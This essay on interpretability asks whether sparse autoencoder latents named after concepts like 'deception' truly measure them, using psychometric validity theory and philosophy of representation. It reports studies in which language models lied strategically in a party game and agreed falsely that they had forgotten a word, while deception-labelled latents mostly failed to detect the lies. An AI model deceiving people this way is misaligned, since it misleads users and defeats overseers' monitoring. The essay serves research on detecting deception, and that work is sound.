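# Do Sparse Features Measure Concepts or Only Preserve Decodable Information?

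## Sparse autoencoders, probes and three claims about a feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into thousands or millions of parts. They look at which texts activate a part and name it after them, for example "French text", "the Golden Gate Bridge" or "deception". SAEs are used in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Much of the interest in them comes from AI safety, because someone who wants to know whether a model is lying would like the part named "deception" to measure deception.

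Whether a sparse feature measures a concept is partly the kind of question psychologists face when they treat a questionnaire score as a measure of anxiety. Nobody can observe anxiety directly, and the questionnaire produces a score whether or not it measures anxiety.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token, called an activation. An activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in that space is also a list of numbers. To find how far the arrow extends in that direction, we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.

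The simplest way to read an activation is one entry, or neuron, at a time. This works badly in language models because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation. If concepts correspond to directions that need not line up with neurons, a network could store more concepts than it has dimensions, an arrangement they call superposition. They demonstrated this in a tiny network that had to compress five inputs of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover all five. When the inputs were usually non-zero, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other,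 and dropped the rest. When each input was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Neighbouring spokes of the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an input of 1 along one spoke also registers as about 0.31 on each neighbour and about −0.81 on each of the two far spokes. The toy network ends in a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes the negative errors but leaves the positive ones as interference. This interference is tolerable as long as the five quantities seldom occur together, which is why superposition depends on sparsity. Larger spaces allow superposition with less interference, since the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A neuron in such a network is partly aligned with many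 concept directions and responds a little to all of them.

That was a toy model, and superposition in full-sized language models is still a hypothesis. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when concepts do not outnumber neurons, and that methods like the SAE can produce interpretable features where there is no superposition. So finding interpretable features does not confirm the superposition hypothesis that motivated the search for them.

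### What a sparse autoencoder computes

If activations are sums of a few concept directions from a very large set, one can try to recover that set from many activations. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) took this approach with small models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They assumed that the network has its own "ground truth" features and hoped to learn a dictionary with a close match for each. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Most of what follows comes from these early papers.

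Write $x$ for an activation. The encoder turns it into a much longer list $z$, the sparse code, with one entry for each unit of the SAE. Such a unit is a latent. For latent $i$, with learned weights $w_i$ and a learned offset $b_i$,

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

The decoder holds a direction $d_i$ for each latent and adds the directions up, each in proportion to its latent's value, to rebuild the activation:

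$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i.$$

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small on average over a large body of text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \lVert d_i \rVert_2.$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the other is an L1 sparsity penalty, weighted by the constant $\lambda$. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by making every $z_i$ tiny and every $d_i$ huge, without becoming any sparser. Cunningham and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of every direction at one. The L1 penalty also pushes down the values of latents that should be active, so $z_i$ tends to understate whatever it tracks. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and sets all but the $K$ largest entries of $z$ to zero.

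Two numbers usually describe the result. L0 is the count of non-zero entries in $z$, averaged over tokens. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. L0 stayed under 300 and explained variance was at least 65%. In the largest, then, fewer than one latent in a hundred thousand was active on a typical token, and about 65% of the latents were "dead", meaning that they never came on in a sample of ten million tokens.

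An SAE's training loss measures how accurately it reconstructs activations and how few latents it uses, not whether those latents correspond to concepts. The hope is that sparse reconstruction will produce meaningful latents, but the loss doesn't guarantee this. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the limiting case of an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly, in effect by keeping one latent for each, without explaining anything.

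In 2026 SAEs are a standard tool with systematic faults, roughly as Barez and colleagues describe them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are good at finding concepts nobody had specified but have tended to perform worse than simpler methods when the concept is known beforehand, a weakness that led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to make SAE research a lower priority.

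### How a latent gets its name

A newly trained latent is identified only by a number. The basic way to name it is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages where the latent's value is highest, and look for what they share. The top passages for latent 31164353 in the largest of the Claude dictionaries mention the Golden Gate Bridge, so the latent is named after the bridge.

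Nobody can do this by hand for millions of latents, so researchers use a language model, a practice called automated interpretation. In the version Cunningham and colleagues used, a language model reads passages that activate the latent and writes a short description. The model then uses the description to predict how strongly the latent will activate on new passages. The correlation between the predicted and actual values is the latent's interpretability score. They printed the results for the first five latents of one dictionary, whose order is arbitrary. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, a description about the letter W scored 0.55, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than chance. On average, the SAE's latents scored higher than neurons and several other ways of choosing directions, but the advantage shrank in later layers and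 was minimal in the last.

In another version of the test, Karvonen and colleagues mixed passages that activate the latent with randomly chosen ones and had the language model identify which ones activate it. Templeton and colleagues instead had Claude 3 Opus grade passages from 0 to 3 on how well they fit the proposed name.

Passages that activate the latent can show that the concept is present when the latent is on, but not that the latent is on whenever the concept is present, because they exclude the passages where it was off. Cunningham and colleagues found a mild case of this in a latent that responded only to apostrophes but missed many of them. Other latents covered the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't". Adding random passages gives only limited help. If a latent really responds to crime fiction, the name "deception" may still score well, since crime fiction is full of deception and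 a random web page seldom contains either.

### Linear probes

A linear probe comes at the activations from the other side. The researcher starts with the concept and a set of labelled examples, say a thousand honest statements and a thousand deceptive ones, and trains a classifier on the activations they produce:

$$\hat{y} = g(w \cdot x + b).$$

Here $w$ is a single learned direction, $b$ an offset, and $g$ a function that turns the result into a prediction. If the probe predicts the property correctly on new examples, the property is decodable from the activations. An SAE latent is computed in nearly the same way, as a weighted sum followed by a simple function. But the probe learns its direction from labels, while the latent's direction is learned from the reconstruction loss and the latent is named afterwards.

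### A latent named "deception"

Automated interpretation might label a latent "deception" because its top passages are about con men, double agents and broken promises. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) examined several such latents in GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, including ones automatically labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation". They had language models play a party game in which the other players demand to know which side the model is on, and a truthful answer would probably lose it the game. All 38 models they tested lied at least once. In most of the lies they examined, the latents with "deception" in their labels did not activate, while one labelled "secrecy in interactions" activated reliably. In another model, Llama 3.3 70B, they turned deception-related latents up and down and the lying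 continued, although doing the same to a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

The study ran only 2 to 30 trials per model, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They suggest that the labels may be wrong or that the SAEs may miss the mechanism behind strategic lying. Another possibility is that the latents respond to talk about deception, whereas the lie in the game is a plain statement of party membership that doesn't mention betrayal. Templeton and colleagues had similarly warned, about their own deception latents, that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

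A person who says that a model "has a deception feature" could mean any of three claims:

1. Decodability: a simple reader, such as a linear probe, can recover from the activations whether a text is deceptive.
2. Measurement: the value of this particular latent tracks deception in the text, and not something that tends to accompany deception.
3. Representation: the model itself carries the latent's state, and uses it, as standing for deception.

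A concept can be decodable from a set of latents even when the latent named after it does not measure it. Deception might shift fifty latents slightly, so that a probe combining them all detects it accurately, while the latent named "deception" responds to thrillers. Templeton and colleagues report one case somewhat like this. They asked Claude to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it falsely agreed. The latent they noticed just before the reply was labelled as representing internal conflicts and dilemmas, and increasing its activation made Claude acknowledge that it still had the word. DeLeeuw and colleagues offer a larger example that is harder to interpret. On 149 prompts that gave a model the chance to trade on inside information, the activations of all latents together separated the replies that made the trade from the refusals, without using any deception labels. But the latents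 that differed most had labels such as "financial trading transactions", so the decodable information may be whether the model traded rather than whether it deceived anyone.

A feature can measure a concept without being the model's representation of it. French is a simpler example than deception. A program that identifies French by counting common words such as "le", "est" and "que" measures French in a text quite well, but it is not part of any language model, and nobody would say that a model represents French by means of it. An SAE is also an outside program. Researchers compute $z$ from a copy of the model's activations, and the model never computes it when it runs normally.

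The word counter takes only the text as input, whereas the latent is computed from the model's own activations, so whatever the latent detects must be inside the model. A latent that measures deception therefore shows that a simple reader can decode deception from the activations, but not that the model uses this information. Barez and colleagues note that activations can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. A latent could track such information faithfully and measure a property of the text very well, even if removing the information would leave the model's output unchanged.

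The representation claim does not guarantee the measurement claim either. A model can misclassify a text, treating an honest mistake as a lie or missing a convincing lie. A latent that represented deception in the model's processing would reflect that error, and anyone using it to check the text would get the wrong answer. Deciding whether an internal state counts as a representation, even a mistaken one, requires separate criteria.

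Templeton and colleagues checked their showcase latents in two ways, which correspond roughly to measurement and representation. They first tested whether the concept is reliably present when the latent is active, which doesn't cover passages where the latent is inactive. They also tested whether changing the latent's value changes the model's behaviour to match. However, a change in output after researchers force a latent to five times its observed maximum is not direct evidence of what the model does without intervention.

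## What psychometrics and operationalism require of a measurement

Whether a latent measures deception depends partly on what counts as measurement. Physicists argued about this in the 1920s and psychologists in the 1950s, and the question is still unsettled. Given the same experimental results, a latent can count as a good measure on one view and not as a measure at all on another.

### Operationalism

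Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before him. Every existing gauge broke down at those levels, so he had to keep devising new ones and ask what "pressure" meant without the old ones. Einstein's special relativity troubled him similarly, because physicists had called events "simultaneous" without noticing that checking this for distant events takes a different procedure than for events in one place. Hasok Chang recounts this background in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009).

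In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman set out operationalism, the view that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". His main example was length. We can measure a football pitch with a ruler, but to measure the distance to the moon we have to time a light signal there and back. Bridgman held that because the operations differ, these are two concepts of length and strictly should have two names. He let scientists use one name if both procedures gave the same numbers wherever both were possible, but he considered this a convenience, not proof that they measure one thing.

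Running a text through a model and an SAE and reading the value of one latent is also an operation. If "deception" means only what this latent fires on, the name can never be wrong. DeLeeuw and colleagues found that latents with "deception" in their labels mostly stayed inactive while models lied in a party game. A strict operationalist could not count that against the latents, because it would show only that the lies were not "deception" in this operational sense. That sense is not useful to someone trying to catch a lying model.

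The philosopher Donald Gillies argued in 1972 that a method that defines a concept is automatically valid, so its validity can't be questioned. Carl Hempel objected that operationalism would break science into endless small concepts, when the aim is a simple system in which laws connect a few. This would be a serious problem for interpretability, since every newly trained SAE is another instrument. Two SAEs trained on the same layer would yield two concepts of deception, and results about one would be no evidence about the other. The physicist Henry Margenau pointed out that operationalism excludes almost nothing if pencil-and-paper calculation counts as an operation, and too much if only laboratory procedures count. Bridgman later admitted that his remark about concepts and operations went too far when people took it out of context.

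Chang thinks it is useful to keep Bridgman's caution about extending a concept to new territory, even if we drop the theory of meaning. His example is Josiah Wedgwood, the 18th-century potter, who wanted to know how hot his kilns were. Mercury boils away and glass melts at such temperatures, so Wedgwood measured how much pieces of clay shrank and assumed that the shrinkage was proportional to the temperature. He later converted his scale to Fahrenheit using the expansion of silver, and got 21,877°F for his air furnace. The chemist John Frederic Daniell criticised Wedgwood's figures without relying on a better thermometer. He argued that silver melts very soon after it reaches a bright red heat, with little extra fuel, so its melting point cannot be four and a half times as high as red heat, as Wedgwood's figures implied. Burning fuel and melting silver are not measurements of temperature,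 but they connected the heat of the kiln to everyday heat closely enough to show that Wedgwood's measurements were wrong.

Applying "deception" to a language model's own statements is an extension of this kind, because people learned the word from dealing with each other. The latent is like Wedgwood's clay. The ways people already check suspected lies are like Daniell's silver. For example, they compare a statement with what the speaker had reason to believe, or watch whether it changes when the speaker has nothing to gain.

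Bridgman came close to this in a little-known part of his book. He counted the stress inside a solid body as physically real because scientists can measure it by several physically distinct operations. He did not count the electric field as real, because he thought it could be detected only through the force and charge that define it. By the same standard, a kind of "deception" that can be detected only by looking at the latent would not count as real.

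### Construct validity and the nomological network

In the 1950s, psychologists had tests for attributes such as anxiety and rigidity but no agreed way of telling which tests worked. They usually correlated a test with a criterion, an outcome of interest in its own right. An employer who tests applicants by having them move blocks, for example, cares only whether the score predicts how well they will do the job. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, accepted this criterion validity where the criterion is what one wants to know. They introduced construct validity for cases where no available criterion fully captures the attribute.

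One of their examples concerns "compulsive rigidity". Suppose a psychologist treats counting the dots in a test figure as a sign of it, and checks this against psychiatrists' ratings. One patient doesn't count the dots, but the psychiatrist rates him as rigid anyway, partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so it would be arbitrary to treat the psychiatrist's rating as the standard for judging the test.

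The labels in a dataset of deceptive texts play the same role as the psychiatrist. If the aim is to predict which messages human moderators will flag as deceptive, their flags are the criterion, and the latent's correlation with them is enough to validate it. If the aim is to detect deception itself, we also need to check whether the flags identify deception correctly.

Cronbach and Meehl used what they called a nomological network in place of a criterion. The network is the set of laws by which a theory connects a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. The laws may be statistical, and at least some must involve observations. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, so the meaning of a new construct with few known laws is vague and becomes more definite as research adds laws.

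They illustrated this with an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation needs no interpretation until somebody claims that X measures proneness to anxiety. X might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat. In further studies, X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how far painful electric shocks impair thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Psychiatric patients with anxiety score highest and psychopathic personalities lowest. X has almost no correlation with social class, vocational aims or values, which makes it hard to maintain that X measures ambition. The case for X as a measure of anxiety therefore depends partly on what it does not correlate with.

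Constructs also differ in how much they claim. In 1948 Kenneth MacCorquodale and Meehl distinguished intervening variables, which only summarise relations between observations, from hypothetical constructs, which also refer to something nobody has observed directly. Hunger can be either. As an intervening variable, it summarises the relation between hours without food and faster eating. As a hypothetical construct, it is a state of the body, such as a need in the tissues. Hours without food may track that state poorly, because animals also differ in how much energy they use.

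The name "deception" for a latent can be read in the same two ways. It may be shorthand for "the texts that activate this latent", in which case the latent's index number would work just as well. Or it may refer to a speaker's attempt to mislead, which covers far more than the texts anyone has examined. It is easy to justify the name in the first sense, by looking at the passages that activate the latent most strongly, and then draw conclusions that require the second.

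A small network for the ambitious sense can start from an ordinary definition of deception, in which a speaker asserts something they believe is false in order to make someone else believe it. A latent that measures deception in text should then behave as follows.

1. Deception depends on what the speaker knows. "I was at home all evening" should raise the latent if earlier text shows that the speaker went out, but not if it shows that the speaker stayed in.
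2. Honest mistakes are not deception, so the latent should stay low when speakers say false things that they believe.
3. Discussing deception is not deceiving anyone. An accurate encyclopedia article about fraud should leave the latent low.
4. People lie more when they gain by it. Over many conversations, the latent's average value should be higher where speakers profit from misleading their listeners.
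5. Lies about different matters are all lies. The latent should respond to a padded expense claim, a denied affair and a bluff in a game, although these share little vocabulary.

A latent for crime fiction would fail the fifth prediction. A latent for false statements would fail only the test about honest mistakes, so a researcher who left that test out could not tell the two constructs apart.

Cronbach and Meehl gave most weight to successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour. They cited a scale from a personality questionnaire that psychologists had built using hospital patients diagnosed as psychopathic. Hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored high on it, and so did professional actors. No simple criterion covers both groups, but clinicians who knew the scale would have expected both results. Success on the expense claim, the affair and the bluff would support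 a deception latent in the same way, and much more strongly than success on three hundred spy novels would.

When a prediction fails, something in the chain of reasoning is wrong, but the failure alone isn't enough to identify which part. The party-game result of DeLeeuw and colleagues counts against the fifth prediction, and Cronbach and Meehl's scheme allows three explanations. The latents may not measure deception. The network may be wrong, perhaps because lying in a game whose rules invite it is not the same kind of thing as fraud. Or the experiment may have been a poor test, with too few trials or with SAEs applied to the wrong layer. A researcher may tentatively adopt any of these explanations, but whoever revises the network or the name has to test the revision on new data. Cronbach and Meehl held that someone who only wants to use the latent should not do so after a sound negative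 result until somebody has explained that result.

They also thought of validity as a matter of degree. Let $s$ be the share of the variation in a score that comes from the construct. In the present case $z$ is the latent's value, $y$ is an imperfect measure of deception, such as human ratings, and $g$ is something unrelated to deception. Then, roughly,

$$r_{zy}^2 \;\le\; s \;\le\; 1 - r_{zg}^2,$$

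where $r$ is the correlation between the two quantities in its subscript. In their example, a creativity test correlates 0.60 with a laboratory measure of creativity and 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which puts $s$ between 36% and 84%. To do this for the latent, one would assemble texts in which deception is equally common in crime fiction and elsewhere. If the latent then correlated 0.3 with the ratings and 0.7 with the genre, between 9% and 51% of its variation would come from deception. The lower limit is shaky, because the raters may be reacting to the same sinister vocabulary as the latent. The calculation also captures only linear relations, and a latent that sits at zero for most texts fits those badly.

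Psychologists have often used the phrase "construct validity" without doing the work it calls for. Schimmack (2021), in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few of them build networks or estimate how valid their measures are, and that some present reliability as if it were validity. He points out that hair length is easy to measure reliably but is not a valid measure of intelligence. An SAE latent is reliable in the trivial sense that the same activation always gives the same value, but this is not evidence that the latent's name is correct.

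### Validity as causation

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) thought the discussion of validity had become too complicated. In *The Concept of Validity*, they argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer measures temperature because temperature exists and makes the mercury expand, regardless of what else temperature correlates with. On their account, researchers who want to validate a test should study how the attribute affects the scores instead of how it relates to other attributes.

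They object to networks partly because correlation cannot substitute for causation. In a library where every deceptive text has a sinister tone and every honest one a cheerful tone, a latent that responds to tone and a latent that responds to deception would correlate equally well with everything else we might measure about the texts, so those correlations could not show which latent responds to deception. They also object that a network gives a term a meaning by describing how it relates to other terms, whereas a measurement needs something in the world for the term to refer to. Borsboom doubted that psychology's sparse networks could single out that thing for more than a few terms, if any.

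For a deception latent, the existence condition seems easy to meet when people wrote the text, since people do try to mislead each other. But deception depends on what the writer believed and intended, and the latent receives only an activation computed from the words. The writer's intention therefore has to affect the words, which affect the activation, which affects the latent. We know the last step exactly because it is the encoder's formula, whereas questionnaire designers have never known as much about how an answer is produced. The weak step is from intention to words. "I'm a liberal" consists of the same words whether it is true or false, so an instrument that reads only the text can't detect the lie unless something else in the text reveals it. The party game was a fairer test in this respect, because the model already had the information about which side it was on when it answered.

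The causal conditions are easier to satisfy than they first appear. A novelist who writes about a con man will probably write about betrayal, and the word "betrayal" may activate the latent. Variation in deception then causes variation in the latent through vocabulary. Under the definition, the latent is valid for such novels, just as ice-cream sales would be a valid measure of temperature. The definition requires the attribute to affect the score but doesn't specify how closely the score must track it. The latent is still not valid for plainly worded lies, where the statement can change from true to false without changing the latent.

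In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) defends nomological networks against Borsboom's criticism. He suggests that the networks Borsboom criticised were thin because it is hard to give the same people many tests, whereas a language model can take thousands. He also thinks the existence condition is too demanding when the attribute is a capability of the model itself, such as reasoning. Interpretability research might one day meet the condition by finding the mechanism responsible, but he considers the results so far, on things like the Golden Gate Bridge or addition, too narrow to give more than partial support.

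Schimmack denies most of the conflict. He reads a nomological network as a structural equation model, a set of equations in which unobserved variables cause observed ones, and believes that Cronbach and Meehl would have used such models if they had existed in 1955. On this reading, the correlations are evidence about causes. This seems right as a description of good research. We would expect the five predictions above to hold if deception did affect the latent, and a researcher who accepts the causal definition would still want to test most of them, along with more direct tests such as editing a text so that only its honesty changes. The two views still disagree about cases like the library, where all the correlations are known but the cause is not. Borsboom and colleagues hold that there is a fact about which latent measures deception, whether or not anyone can discover it in such a case.

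### Validity of an interpretation

Cronbach and Meehl remarked in passing that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". Samuel Messick turned this into a general theory in 1989, and Michael Kane later refined it. Both treat validity as a property of an interpretation and use of scores rather than of the test itself, so the same scores can justify one conclusion and fail to justify another. The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, from the three main American associations in the field, takes the same position. Bandalos (2018), in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, notes that social scientists widely regard the *Standards* as an authority.

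Kane asked test users to write down the inferences that lead from a performance to a decision, and then to look for evidence for the weakest ones. Suppose a company wants to flag a model's reply as a lie whenever the deception latent exceeds some threshold. It must first combine the latent's values across the reply into one score, for instance by taking the highest value at any token, and justify that choice. It must then argue that the score would be similar if the model had worded the same reply differently, that results on test dialogues carry over to real conversations, and that the threshold gives an acceptable balance of missed lies and false alarms. The party-game result undermines the inference from the texts that usually activate the latent to the model's own lies, but a historian who uses the same latent to find novels about double agents doesn't need that inference.

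Messick included the consequences of using a test in his assessment of validity, and this has drawn the most criticism. If a latent tracks deception accurately and a company uses it to punish employees unfairly, the company seems to be at fault, not the measurement. Freiesleben also worries that this account makes validity too broad, and adds that the account gives little help in working out what a construct like deception is. Kane himself accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network to support them.

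Most recent attempts to bring validity theory into AI evaluation follow Messick and Kane, although Freiesleben wants researchers to draw up a network before they write a benchmark. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, object to giving language models personality and intelligence tests that psychologists calibrated on people. Average human scores on a common personality test lie near the middle of a five-point scale. A model that gives the same answer to every question can also score near the middle, because some questions are scored in reverse. Comparing averages is therefore a very weak test of whether the model has a personality. Sühr and colleagues ask for evidence of measurement invariance, which means that people and models with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of scores. The equivalent for a latent is $F(z \mid \xi, g) = F(z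 \mid \xi)$, where $F$ is the distribution of the latent's values, $\xi$ is how deceptive a text is, and $g$ is whether a person or a model wrote it. A latent validated only on human writing might not meet this condition.

### Refining the measure and the concept together

To check whether a latent measures deception, we need some idea of what deception is. If that idea is vague or partly mistaken, a better one will have to come at least in part from measurements. This looks circular. Coherentists about measurement accept the circularity and argue that scientists overcome the problem by repeatedly using the concept and the measure to correct each other. Chang set out this view, under the name epistemic iteration, in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*.

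Cronbach and Meehl had already described the process. People originally judged heat by touch, and took mercury columns seriously only because the columns rose and fell roughly with what they felt. But observers agreed on the mercury readings, samples of the same material melted at almost the same reading, and the pressure of a gas rose nearly in a straight line with it. Eventually the kinetic theory explained why heat makes mercury expand. By then people trusted a thermometer over the sense of touch that had once been the only evidence for it. Intelligence tests had a similar history. Psychologists valued Alfred Binet's scale at first because children's scores agreed with their teachers' opinions. By the 1950s, if three teachers called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, psychologists would look for the reason in the child's study habits or in the teachers.

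An SAE latent might one day give us reason to correct human labels in this way, but disagreement with the labels would not be enough. We would have grounds for trusting the latent where it conflicts with human raters if it predicted more regularly than they did which speakers later contradict themselves, or which claims turn out to be ones the speaker knew were false. No such evidence supports the deception latents that DeLeeuw and colleagues examined. Their results might still help refine the concept, because the latent labelled "secrecy in interactions" did respond to the lies. Perhaps "deception" combines concealing one's position with betraying someone's trust, and a model handles these differently. A coherentist would test this hypothesis and be willing to split the concept if it held up.

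If we can rename a latent after each failure, almost any result can count as progress. If a latent misses plain lies, we can rename it "deception in stories". If it then misses fairy tales, we can rename it "deception in stories for adults". Automated interpretation makes new names easy to produce. Cronbach and Meehl's rule about new data offers some protection, because the texts that suggested a new name cannot also be the evidence for it. Chang's standard of empirical content, which he takes from his reading of Bridgman, also helps. By that standard, a revision should increase the number of relations that observation can test, and narrowing the name after every failure reduces that number.

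### Different verdicts on the same latent

These accounts differ on a hypothetical latent that responds to the vocabulary of secrets and betrayal. Over a large collection of novels and news reports, its value correlates 0.6 with human ratings of how much deception a text contains, but it stays at zero in dialogues where one speaker tells another a plain lie.

Under Bridgman's slogan, the latent is a perfect measure of its own kind of deception. Under his fuller view, the latent and the raters should not share a name, because they disagree in dialogues, where both procedures are possible. Cronbach and Meehl would count the correlation in the latent's favour and the dialogues against it, and look for a prediction that separates deception from vocabulary. For Borsboom and colleagues, the question is what causes the latent's activation to change. Suppose we rewrote the novels in neutral language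 but kept every deception in the plot. If the latent dropped to zero, then deception had only ever affected it through certain words, and it does not measure deception in the dialogues. Kane would accept the latent for searching a newspaper archive for stories about fraud but reject it for monitoring a model. A coherentist might keep it as a measure of talk about deception, and use its disagreement with the raters to separate such talk from the act of deceiving.

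Another hypothetical latent responds weakly to any gap between what speakers say and what the text shows they know. Many irrelevant things also affect it, so its correlation with the same ratings is only 0.2. Borsboom and colleagues would call it valid, since deception exists and affects it. Cronbach and Meehl would assign it a low degree of validity on present evidence, with a tentative lower limit of 4%. Kane's answer would again depend on the use. The latent is too noisy to show whether a single message is a lie. But if the irrelevant influences are independent from message to message, averaging over 1,000 messages shrinks their effect about 32-fold, and the latent might show quite well whether one version of a model lies more than another. A researcher who ranked the two latents by their agreement with human ratings would discard this one and keep the one that responds to vocabulary.

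## When an internal state represents a concept

If the latent named "deception" activates on an honest encyclopedia article about fraud, it has failed to measure deception, but the model may not have made an error. The model is mistaken if it treats the article as deceptive, but not if it uses this state for any discussion of fraud. The researcher's concept sets the standard for a measurement claim. To claim that the state represents something is to hold that the model's own processing sets a standard, so that the state stands for something and can be wrong about it.

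Machine-learning researchers often call any activation a "representation", which would make it trivially true that an internal state represents a concept. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses the word as philosophers of cognitive science do, so that a state represents a property only if saying so helps explain how the system succeeds or fails at a task.

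### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the thing that represents, from its content, the thing represented. The lines on a map are a vehicle, and the coast they trace is the content. Interpretability researchers tend to use "feature" for both. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from a paper by Chris Olah and colleagues, where "features are connected by weights", which makes them parts of the network, but neurons also recognise "dog related features", which are parts of a picture.

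A latent's direction and values describe a possible vehicle, and deception is a possible content. Evidence about one may not settle the other. A researcher might show that a model represents deception somewhere without showing that this latent represents it, or describe the latent's geometry exactly without knowing what it represents.

Harding adds that one vehicle can carry several contents, and that a single activation carries no information by itself, just as a signal flag means nothing outside a code. The vehicle is therefore the whole pattern of activations across many inputs. For a latent, that includes the texts on which its value is zero.

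### Harding's three criteria

Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model from Google, wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suggests BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, we need to know what it means for an activation to represent or misrepresent a word's part of speech. Harding proposes three criteria (information, use and misrepresentation) and a test for each. The tests divide the model at some layer into an earlier part, which turns the text into an activation $x$, and a later part, which turns $x$ into the output.

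Activations meet the information criterion if the property is decodable from them. Let $C$ be the property, $H(C)$ our uncertainty about it in bits, and $L$ a probe's expected prediction loss on new examples (the cross-entropy, also in bits). The information that the activations carry about the property is then

$$I(C;x) = H(C) - H(C \mid x) \;\ge\; H(C) - L.$$

If nouns and verbs are equally common, $H(C)$ is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about whether a word is a noun or a verb. This test has the same mathematical limits as any probing result. To support a claim about one latent, the probe would have to read only that latent's value, since the information may be elsewhere in the activation.

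The use criterion requires that the later part of the model rely on this information. Harding's test is to remove the information and see whether the model does its task worse. The trouble is that nobody knows quite what to remove. We can write down all the arithmetic in the later layers without learning how they extract a part of speech, or whether they do. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the later layers. A suitable probe predicts the property well and is a plausible imitation of those layers, which might mean that it is linear and no larger than necessary. A change $a$ to the activation removes information if every suitable probe $p$ becomes less certain:

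$$H\big(p(a(x))\big) > H\big(p(x)\big).$$

The change must also leave probes' predictions for all other properties roughly unchanged. Otherwise, a researcher who removes information about grammatical number (singular or plural) may also disrupt information about sentence structure, and wrongly conclude from the model's errors that it was using number.

The change must also make the output worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If the two become equally likely after the change, the model no longer distinguishes singular from plural. If it instead switches to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, its score on the task may also fall, but it still favors the singular verb.

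Activations can misrepresent a property only if they carry information about it and can still be wrong about it on a particular input. To test for this, the researcher changes the activation so that the probes' predictions move towards the true answer, again leaving other properties alone. In the waltz example, the predictions would move towards "noun". If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word. Similarly, a deception latent might be high when the model accuses an honest speaker of lying. If lowering only that latent makes the model withdraw the accusation, that is evidence of misrepresentation.

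No experiment can check every probe and every other property, so Harding treats these tests as an ideal that real experiments approach by degrees. Sometimes nobody can change the information about one property without changing the information about another, because the two are so closely linked. Harding accepts that there may then be no fact about which one the activations represent.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues from probing and intervention studies that language models have states that carry information about the world and affect their outputs. These two properties roughly match Harding's first two criteria. Researchers have studied misrepresentation in language models much less, and it poses the biggest problem for naming latents.

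### Cow, or cow or horse at night

Suppose a state in an image model activates for cows and also for horses at night. We could take it to mean "cow" and conclude that the model mistakes horses at night for cows, or take it to mean "cow or horse at night" and conclude that the model has made no mistake. Whatever else activates the state, we can always add it to the meaning with another "or". The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave this puzzle its best-known form, the disjunction problem, in 1984. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains it with a state caused by dogs but also by foxes that are badly lit or far away.

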